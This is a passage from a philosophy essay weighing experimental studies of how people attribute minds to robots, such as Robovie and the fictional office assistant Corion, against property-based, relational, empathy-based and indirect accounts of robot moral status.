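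Danaher could accept much of this. He uses "behaviour" broadly enough to include the observable workings of a brain, so he could also include those of a robot. But someone who knows how a robot produces its cries may then have better evidence than someone who has lived with it for years. Danaher resists this conclusion because he thinks close similarity to human behaviour would "swamp everything else", including the robot's materials and origin. His view would be reasonable if robots came to resemble us by accident, but it is much less reasonable when companies design them to do so.

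### Telling people who is speaking

If the causes of a robot's behaviour matter this much, people's attributions are more informative when they take those causes into account. There is evidence that adults do this, at least when they judge a robot's ability to think. For her dissertation, *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, Gary (2014) showed people the same video of a robot but told them different things about what controlled it.

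The robot, Robovie, encouraged a man called Matt and showed him pictures while he designed a Zen rock garden, but it suggested no designs of its own. Hidden experimenters controlled it, as in the closet study by Kahn and colleagues. Eighty people watched a four-minute video online. Gary told half of them that hidden experimenters were controlling the robot. She told the other half that Robovie spoke, moved and made eye contact on its own, and that the person in the hidden room was only checking the recording.

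People rated Robovie's agency, meaning abilities such as remembering, thinking and making plans, on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who thought that it acted on its own gave it an average of 2.95, compared with 1.38 among those who thought that somebody controlled it, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. Matt scored just over 5 in both groups, so the description had not simply made people give higher ratings in general. People were also more willing to put Robovie's name on an award for the garden if they thought that it acted on its own (52.5 per cent against 22.5 per cent).

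In another study, Gary recruited 320 people and analysed answers from 303 to find out which kind of behaviour mattered. She described Robovie's speech, movement and eye contact separately, so that one person might read that it spoke by itself while an experimenter steered it, and another might read the reverse. Only the description of its speech affected how much agency people saw in it. The average scores work out at about 2.4 when people thought that the speech was Robovie's own and 1.5 when they thought that an experimenter was supplying it. (The overall averages that Gary prints, 2.11 and 1.78, don't match her figures for the individual groups.)

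This doesn't prove that speech matters more than movement or gaze in general. Gary points out that Robovie and Matt took twelve turns in conversation during the video, while the robot moved towards the garden for only about a second and made eye contact with Matt three times. People may have ignored what they read about the robot's movements because they hardly saw it move.

Gary also interviewed 48 adults after they watched a longer video, this time asking about emotions. The table shows some of their average ratings of Robovie, again on a scale from 0 to 6.

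| Robovie's capacity for | Told that it acted on its own | Told that an experimenter controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering things | 4.50 | 2.58 |
| Making plans and working towards a goal | 3.88 | 1.21 |
| Thinking | 2.96 | 0.67 |
| Understanding how others feel | 1.79 | 0.29 |
| Experiencing emotions | 0.88 | 0.17 |

Learning that Robovie acted on its own made these adults much more willing to say it could think, but hardly any more willing to say it could feel. A human assistant in the same role scored 5.83 for emotions. Of the 24 people who thought Robovie acted on its own, two thirds said it would be unfair to Robovie to leave its name off an award, but only three (12.5 per cent) said it could experience the unfairness. Among those who thought an experimenter controlled it, 33.3 per cent said the omission would be unfair to Robovie and 4.2 per cent said it could experience the unfairness.

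In each of these comparisons, both groups saw the same robot do the same things, so Robovie's behaviour can't explain the differences. The differences don't look like wishful thinking either. If a hidden person supplies a robot's words, those words are evidence about that person's intelligence, so it makes sense to give the robot less credit. The children who met Cog were harder to influence, and most saw it in much the same way after a demonstration of how it worked. But they had already played with Cog, while Gary's participants read about Robovie before they saw it, so age may not be why the children were harder to influence.

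However, Gary's participants were responding to what she told them about the causes of Robovie's behaviour, and what she told most of them was at least partly false. Robovie was under remote control throughout. Those who believed it spoke for itself reasoned sensibly, but they saw more of a mind in it than the facts justified. A company that exaggerates its robot's independence could mislead customers in the same way.

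Knowing that a robot speaks for itself is also not enough to judge whether it feels. A language model chooses its own words in Gary's sense, since no hidden person types them, but it learned how to talk about feelings from people. Researchers would have to vary what people know about where the signs of feeling came from to find out whether attributions can become better evidence. They could show everyone the same whimpering robot, tell some people that its designers had added the whimper to make it lovable, and tell others that it had begun to whimper without anyone programming or training it to. If the people who knew about the designers called the robot sad less often, they would be making fewer attributions where the whimper is the weakest evidence of feeling.

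## Should people's reactions count towards a robot's moral status?

When someone says a robot is sad, that is usually weak evidence of what the robot feels. The remark may still affect how she thinks people ought to treat the robot, and some philosophers think it should. Knowing what prompts people's moral concern for machines in practice helps in judging whether those philosophers are right.

### Which machines people care about

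Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, ran a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers use to find out which product features matter most to buyers. They showed each of 1,163 American adults 13 pairs of descriptions of artificial beings and asked which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions covered seven of 11 features, and the level of each feature varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a being. The table shows most of the results.

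| Feature of the artificial being | Rise in the chance that people chose it as more wrong to harm |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 percentage points |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body (compared with no body) | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts without human control | 10.6 |
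| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Has a robot-like body (compared with no body) | 6.6 |

Except in the two rows about bodies, the figures compare a being that has the feature "to a great extent" with one that does not have it at all. The descriptions mentioned only behaviour, such as expressing emotions rather than feeling them, because some people think no machine could feel anything.

Trying to avoid damage is the feature that most resembles a reaction to pain, yet it mattered only about half as much as acting on moral judgements. Someone who thinks that harm is wrong because it hurts would expect the opposite, since a selfish machine could suffer as much as a kind one. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people find AI threatening, and so care about an AI only if it seems to mean well. In an earlier version of the paper, *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, Ladak,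 Harris and Anthis read the same data as showing that people care more about machines the more human they seem. The results fit both explanations, and on either one, people's concern depends heavily on things that have little to do with whether a machine can suffer.

The figures rank the features but don't measure how much people care about any machine, because participants had to choose one of the two beings even if they saw nothing wrong with harming either.

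*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a total of 2,702 American adults read about a fictional office assistant called Corion. Some people read that Corion was sentient and had felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze entered the room. Others read that Corion was autonomous and had turned itself on when the breeze came and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. Comparison groups read that Corion lacked the capacity in question. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

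Describing Corion as sentient raised people's ratings of its sentience from about 6 to 69 out of 100, but had little effect on their moral views. Their agreement with statements such as that it is wrong to damage robots without their consent rose by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). In a separate experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised agreement by about 0.6 points. These effects may be small because the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general, and a person can accept that Corion feels without believing that other machines do.

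The last two experiments varied sentience and autonomy together. In the larger one, with 1,451 people, moral concern was lowest when Corion was neither sentient nor autonomous. Either capacity raised it, but having both did not raise it significantly further. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience increases moral consideration more than autonomy does. Their evidence is mixed. Autonomy had the larger effect when they tested each capacity separately, and their combined analysis of all four experiments included outcomes other than moral concern, such as how much of a mind people saw in Corion.

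### One robot in the family, one in its box

Suppose a manufacturer has to take apart one of two robots of the same model. One has been with a family for five years. The children have given it a name, they say goodnight to it, and they are sure it likes them. The other is still in its box in a warehouse. The family's robot stores nothing about its past, so its hardware and software still match those of the robot in the box.

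Most people would presumably choose the one in the box. But would they be sparing the family's robot for its own sake, or for the family's?

According to the property view, a being's moral status depends on what it is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, who reject this view, set out its reasoning in three steps. A certain property, such as sentience, is enough for moral status; this being has the property; so this being has moral status. It follows that the two robots have the same status. If robots of this model can suffer, the manufacturer could wrong either of them, and if they can't, it could wrong neither. (The robot in the box is switched off, but people don't lose their moral status when they fall asleep.)

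The manufacturer would still have a good reason to spare the family's robot, because the children would be upset otherwise. But that is a duty to the children, who could have the same claim if they were attached to an old sofa.

The family's reactions might also be evidence that their robot can feel, but the two robots are identical, so any such evidence applies equally to the one in the box. If five years of careful observation gave the family good reason to think their robot suffers, the manufacturer would have the same reason to worry about every unsold robot. On the property view, people's reactions can therefore be evidence for or against both robots having moral status, but they can't give one robot a higher status than the other.

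If a robot had learned from the family and could miss the children, it would have an interest in staying with them that the robot in the box lacked. That interest would come from what the robot had become, and the robot would still have it if the children had stopped caring about the robot.

On this view, the family's belief is evidence about the robot only if it came from engagement rather than projection, and even then it is mainly evidence about the robot's behaviour. If the children are only pretending, they aren't making a claim about the robot, so their game isn't evidence either way.

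### Does the relationship come first?

In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) calls the property view the "standard" approach and argues for a relational view, in which moral status depends on how people relate to a being. He and Gunkel, both philosophers of technology, are the best-known defenders of the relational view.

Philosophers disagree about which property gives a being moral status, and even if they agreed on sentience, nobody can check directly whether a machine has it. More demanding tests, such as rationality, may also exclude small children and people with severe dementia, though hardly anyone doubts that they matter. Coeckelbergh therefore proposes, in *Towards a social-relational approach*, that a robot's moral status should depend on its features as people experience them within a particular relationship and society, rather than on certain knowledge of what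 it is really like.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also claim that people already treat some beings as important and others as things, and justify this afterwards by "finding" the right properties in the beings they care about. As they put it, we have "projected the morally relevant properties onto or into those others". The property view puts these steps in the opposite order, with people first discovering that a being can suffer and then concluding that they should treat it well. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh mean their claim to apply to humans and animals as well as robots.

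If the relational view is right, the family came to see feelings in their robot through living with it, naming it and looking after it, rather than finding out that it had feelings and then welcoming it into their home. The robot in the box has no such place in anyone's life. On this view, the two robots therefore differ in moral standing, not just in how upset people would be to lose them.

There is some evidence that people reason from how a robot is treated to whether it has a mind. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment by Tanibe and colleagues in which people who saw someone help a damaged robot thought it more capable of feeling. Pauketat and colleagues cite another in which people attributed more of a mind to a robot after imagining others being kind to it. But the Corion experiments show that people also reason in the other direction, since reading that a machine had a certain capacity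 made them somewhat more concerned about machines.

Neither finding settles what gives a being moral status. People may decide whom to care about before they know the facts, and they may decide wrongly. Slave owners who denied that slaves had the same feelings as they did also fitted their beliefs to a decision they had already made. The obvious criticism is that the slaves suffered whatever the owners thought. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are right that people have often used properties such as rationality to exclude others from moral concern. But someone who defends sentience as the test can reply that these people chose the wrong property, or lied about who had it.

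The argument from ignorance has a similar gap. If I can't tell whether there is a cat in a closed box, I should be careful with the box, but my uncertainty doesn't make the cat's existence depend on my relationship with it. Likewise, uncertainty about whether a robot can suffer is a reason for caution, but no reason to think that the robot's status depends on whether a family has grown fond of it.

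### What happens to robots that nobody likes?

If the children grow up and the family puts the robot in the attic and forgets about it, then on the relational view it would seem to lose whatever standing their affection gave it. That may not seem alarming for a robot, but a theory of moral status should also work for a stray dog that everyone in the village hates, or a prisoner whom nobody visits. Such beings need moral status most, because nobody will protect them out of love.

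The problem could also arise for machines. *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2022) summarises a survey in which Martínez and Winter asked American adults to assume that sentient AI existed. Only about a third were likely to favour giving it legal personhood and standing to sue. Someone can deny a being legal standing and still think it wrong to hurt it, but the result suggests that a machine could really suffer and get little public support.

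Critics such as Vincent Müller and Kęstutis Mosakas usually put this objection in terms of relativism. They say that without fixed criteria, people could make inconsistent judgements and there would be no way to say who was right. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that moral status is a social fact, which an individual can't change at will. Similarly, a banknote has value only because people treat it as valuable, but one person can't make it worthless by deciding that it is. They also prefer to call their position pluralism, meaning that people share norms but interpret and apply them differently in different places.

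This reply protects the family's robot from one child's bad mood, but not the stray dog, which the whole village dislikes. Social facts can be both stable and unjust, as the history of slavery shows. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to criticise such exclusion, and say that their approach makes this easier because it draws attention to who has the power to decide. That may help people notice an injustice. But to say that the villagers are wrong about the dog, one needs to point to something their dislike can't take away, most obviously its pain.

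Gunkel could reply that having a relationship with someone is different from being popular. He draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person makes a claim on us simply by facing us, before we know anything about them and whether or not we like them. On this reading, the hated dog makes a claim on every villager who meets it. But the second robot would also make a claim on the manufacturer as soon as the manufacturer opened the box. The five years with the family would then matter much less than they seemed to, and the theory would have to explain why the robot makes a claim on the manufacturer and the cardboard box does not.

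Henrik Skaug Sætra thinks that any such explanation will bring the properties back. He argues that the relational view is really the property view, because how people relate to a thing depends on what it is like. The two robots show that properties can't fully explain how people relate to a thing. Their properties are the same, so only their histories can explain why a family loves one and nobody loves the other. But Sætra is partly right, because the robot's face, voice and movements made the relationship possible, and no family would have formed the same one with a brick. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh accept that properties play a role, but only as they appear to people who are already in a relationship with the thing.

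A simpler way to account for the family's history is to separate a being's moral status from the special duties that some people have towards it. Parents owe their own daughter more than they owe a stranger's, though both children have the same moral status. If robots of this model can suffer, the family may owe their own robot more than the one in the box, because they have taken it in and led it (or at least themselves) to expect that they will care for it. If it can't suffer, they may still owe it to one another to treat it with respect, as they would a grandmother's wedding ring. This explains why the relationship matters without implying that a sentient robot has no moral status when nobody wants it.

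On the relational view, an attribution that began as projection is no less important, since Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think that people project the relevant properties onto everyone. Engagement still matters, because the view requires a relationship. A man who falls in love with the picture on the box may project a great deal onto the robot inside, but he has never interacted with it. Pretence is harder to classify. Coeckelbergh has argued that people help to create moral status by declaring it, but two actors who exchange vows on stage don't become married. A family that only played at caring for its robot would presumably not have given it any standing, yet after five years the family might not know whether it was still playing. In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) recommends less certainty and more patience in thinking about moral standing, and cases like this support him.

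### From seeing someone to owing them something

Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, reaches a conclusion close to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's by studying empathy. He distinguishes three kinds. Someone who sees a man crying may work out that the man is sad, may come to feel sad too, or may see that the man is sad without thinking about it. Quick calls the third kind basic or phenomenological empathy, because it comes from phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. In basic empathy we meet something as an "experiencing Other", a being with experiences of its own.

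His argument has four premises:

- The feelings that people have for robots are as genuine as those they have for other people, whatever goes on inside the robot.
- Meeting something as an experiencing Other is the same kind of experience, whatever the thing is.
- When people see an action as intentional, they see it as coming from an experiencing Other.
- Whatever people meet as an experiencing Other is due some moral consideration.

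Quick concludes that a robot deserves at least minimal consideration if someone empathises with it. Sympathy involves more, because it includes judging that the other is in serious trouble, is not to blame, and matters. The family's robot would therefore get some consideration from the family, and more if they felt sorry for it. The robot in the box would get none until somebody empathised with it.

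The first premise is plausible. In experiments by Bartneck and Hu, modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, people showed compassion for a robot when they had to give it electric shocks. They all went on to the highest voltage, but there is no reason to think they were faking their compassion. The third premise is more doubtful. Gary's participants credited Robovie with plans but hardly any emotions, so people can evidently see purpose in what a robot does without seeing a being that feels. Quick could answer that the ratings recorded what participants believed, not how the robot struck them as they watched.

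The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which moves from how people encounter a robot to what they owe it. Quick defends this premise with the philosopher Max Scheler's account of brutality. According to Scheler, a brutal person perceives what another is feeling and disregards it, so someone who truly mistakes a man for a log of wood, and treats him like one, is not being brutal. Quick infers that people who see a robot as suffering and ignore this make the same kind of mistake as a brutal person, because they refuse to take in what they themselves experience.

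But a brutal person does wrong because somebody is actually suffering. Quick takes his first premise from Edith Stein, who wrote that if I love a person who turns out not to be as I thought, I have loved "a phantom", though the love was still genuine. Her example seems to count against his conclusion, because if the person I loved never existed, I don't owe them anything, even though my love was real.

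Quick considers a version of this objection. A child may be afraid of a monster in the closet while knowing that there isn't one, and she should not let the fear guide what she does. Likewise, the objection goes, someone who knows that a robot doesn't suffer should not act on his impression that it does. Quick answers that overcoming a baseless fear practises courage, whereas overcoming the impression that a robot has experiences practises dehumanisation. That seems to assume what he needs to prove. Medical students train on mannequins that groan and bleed, and have to carry on even though the mannequin seems to be in pain. They are learning to stay calm when someone needs them, and nobody would call that a vice.

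Quick's account also has trouble with people who feel no empathy. He says that someone who genuinely experiences a robot as a mere thing does nothing wrong in treating it as one. Yet he says that someone who sees a human being as a log of wood dehumanises her, even if they have never met her as an experiencing Other. The natural explanation is that she has experiences and the robot, as far as anyone knows, does not. But then her moral status depends on her capacity to feel rather than on how anyone meets her.

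A weaker version of Quick's claim is easier to defend. If a robot seems to someone to be suffering and he knows nothing else about it, he has some reason to be gentle until he finds out more. Being gentle takes little effort and guards against a serious mistake. However, this version treats his impression as evidence, which the property view already allows, and he could set that impression aside once he knew why the robot whimpered.

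Quick presents the argument without distinguishing projection from engagement. On this argument, people who see pain in a robot's face because they are anxious have met an experiencing Other just as much as people who watched the robot react to them. A sad visitor could therefore owe the robot more than a cheerful one. Pretence raises a different problem. If people treat a robot as the depiction of a character, they meet the character as suffering, and it isn't clear what, if anything, they owe to the plastic and motors that portray it.

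### Being cruel to something that feels nothing

The last of the four positions doesn't require the robot to have any moral status. Darling (2015), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, notes that most discussions of robot rights imagine a distant future where robots are "just like us", as in the film *Blade Runner*. She points out that in the novel it is based on, the main character instead falls in love with an android that only pretends to love him back. She argues that we should protect robots because of what cruelty to them does to people. Kant argued similarly about animals. He thought that we have no duties to a dog itself, but that a man who is cruel to dogs damages his own humanity and will become hard in his dealings with people.

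On this indirect view, it would be worse to smash the family's robot than the one in the box, especially in front of the children, but only because of the act and the people involved. If a warehouse worker opened the box, switched the robot on and tortured it because he enjoyed its screams, he might damage his character as much as if he had tortured the family's robot. An engineer who quietly dismantled either robot for parts would not be cruel.

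Part of the argument depends on the factual claim that people who are cruel to robots become crueller to humans or animals. Darling's experiment with the robot bug Frank tested whether empathetic people hesitate to hit a robot, so it doesn't show whether hitting one makes people less empathetic. Violence towards robots might have no effect on how people treat one another if they keep the two separate, as they do with violence in films and games.

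Another version relies on virtue and doesn't need that evidence. Coeckelbergh describes the view that mistreating a robot is a vice because the habit is bad for a person's character. But if the robot feels nothing, it is not obvious that kindness is the virtue the situation calls for. A person can also get all the practice she needs by being kind to her friends and her dog.

Concern for people doesn't always favour protecting robots, either. Ladak and colleagues cite a study by Laestadius and colleagues in which some Replika users felt guilty for causing the chatbot's "death" by deleting the app, or for failing to give it enough emotional support. If what matters is the effect on people, an owner whose robot makes her feel guilty for going on holiday has a reason to care about it less.

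Worries about human character also make it hard to say which treatment counts as abuse. Formanek (2025), in *Is It Wrong to Kick Kickable?*, argues that they are an inadequate guide because robots are both products that people use and participants in social life. For example, a company might sell a robot goalkeeper for children to kick balls at, and perhaps to kick. Formanek uses the idea of sociomorphing to distinguish everyday use of a robot from mistreatment. This seems promising because it focuses on what a particular robot does with people rather than on how human it looks.

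On the indirect view, it makes almost no difference whether people attribute feelings to a robot through projection or engagement. It matters much more whether they believe the robot has those feelings. A boy who sincerely thinks the robot is in pain and hits it again is choosing to hurt someone, even if he is wrong about the robot. His sister, who treats the robot as a character in a game and pretends that it dies painfully, may be no crueller than a child playing with toy soldiers. If the boy saw only a machine, he might be careless with expensive property, but he wouldn't be cruel.

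### Building robots that get the right reaction

If people's reactions are a poor guide to what a robot is owed, one remedy is to design robots that prompt more accurate reactions. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo propose that designers build artificial systems that evoke emotional reactions fitting the systems' actual capacities and moral status. Schwitzgebel had already defended a similar principle with Mara Garza in 2015. Ladak and colleagues explain that, under this principle, engineers should consider giving a sentient machine features that make people care about it, and should avoid such features in a machine with no moral status.

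Mistakes in either direction are harmful. If people feel too little for a machine that can suffer, they may hurt it without hesitation, and could do so on a huge scale because software is cheap to copy. If they feel too much for a machine that can't suffer, they may give it money, time and affection that other people or animals need. Guilt like that of the Replika users would then also be needless suffering.

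The proposal makes most sense on the property view, because it assumes that a robot has an actual status for people's reactions to fit. On a purely relational view, designers could hardly fail to match reactions to status. If a company made its robots more lovable, more families would love them, and the robots would therefore have more of the standing that the families thought they had.

The conjoint experiment suggests how designers might carry out the proposal and why it would be difficult. Expressing emotion and acting on moral judgements were the two features that most affected people's concern for a robot, and cooperating with humans also had a large effect. Designers could make an unfeeling robot express less emotion, but no sensible designer would make it less ethical or less cooperative to stop people caring about it too much. An unfeeling robot that behaves well will therefore tend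 to attract more concern than it deserves, unless something else about it reminds people that it can't feel. The conflict is more direct for companion robots such as Paro, since a robot seal that nobody felt anything for would be of little use to a lonely person.

Matching people's reactions to a machine's moral status is also hard when nobody knows what that status is. Pauketat and colleagues (2026) report that most experts believe AI sentience is possible and agree that no existing system has it, while many laypeople believe that some AI is already sentient or will be before 2030. If the experts are right, designers should for now worry mainly about machines that seem to feel more than they do. But people also exclude most AI systems from moral concern, so if engineers ever built a machine that could suffer, failing to care about it could become the more serious mistake.

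Pauketat and colleagues suggest that designers could adjust how autonomous and how sentient a chatbot seems, but their experiments show that these impressions are hard to adjust separately. When people read a description of Corion as autonomous, they rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale, though the description did not mention feelings. Companies that sell more independent assistants may therefore make them seem more sentient without intending to.

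Telling people plainly whether a robot can feel may help. When people also read whether or not Corion could feel, its autonomy had only a very small effect on how sentient they thought it was (a partial eta squared of 0.02). But these people had only read about Corion. Learning how Cog worked barely changed how the children at MIT saw it, and a notice on the box may have little effect on a family that has said goodnight to its robot for five years.
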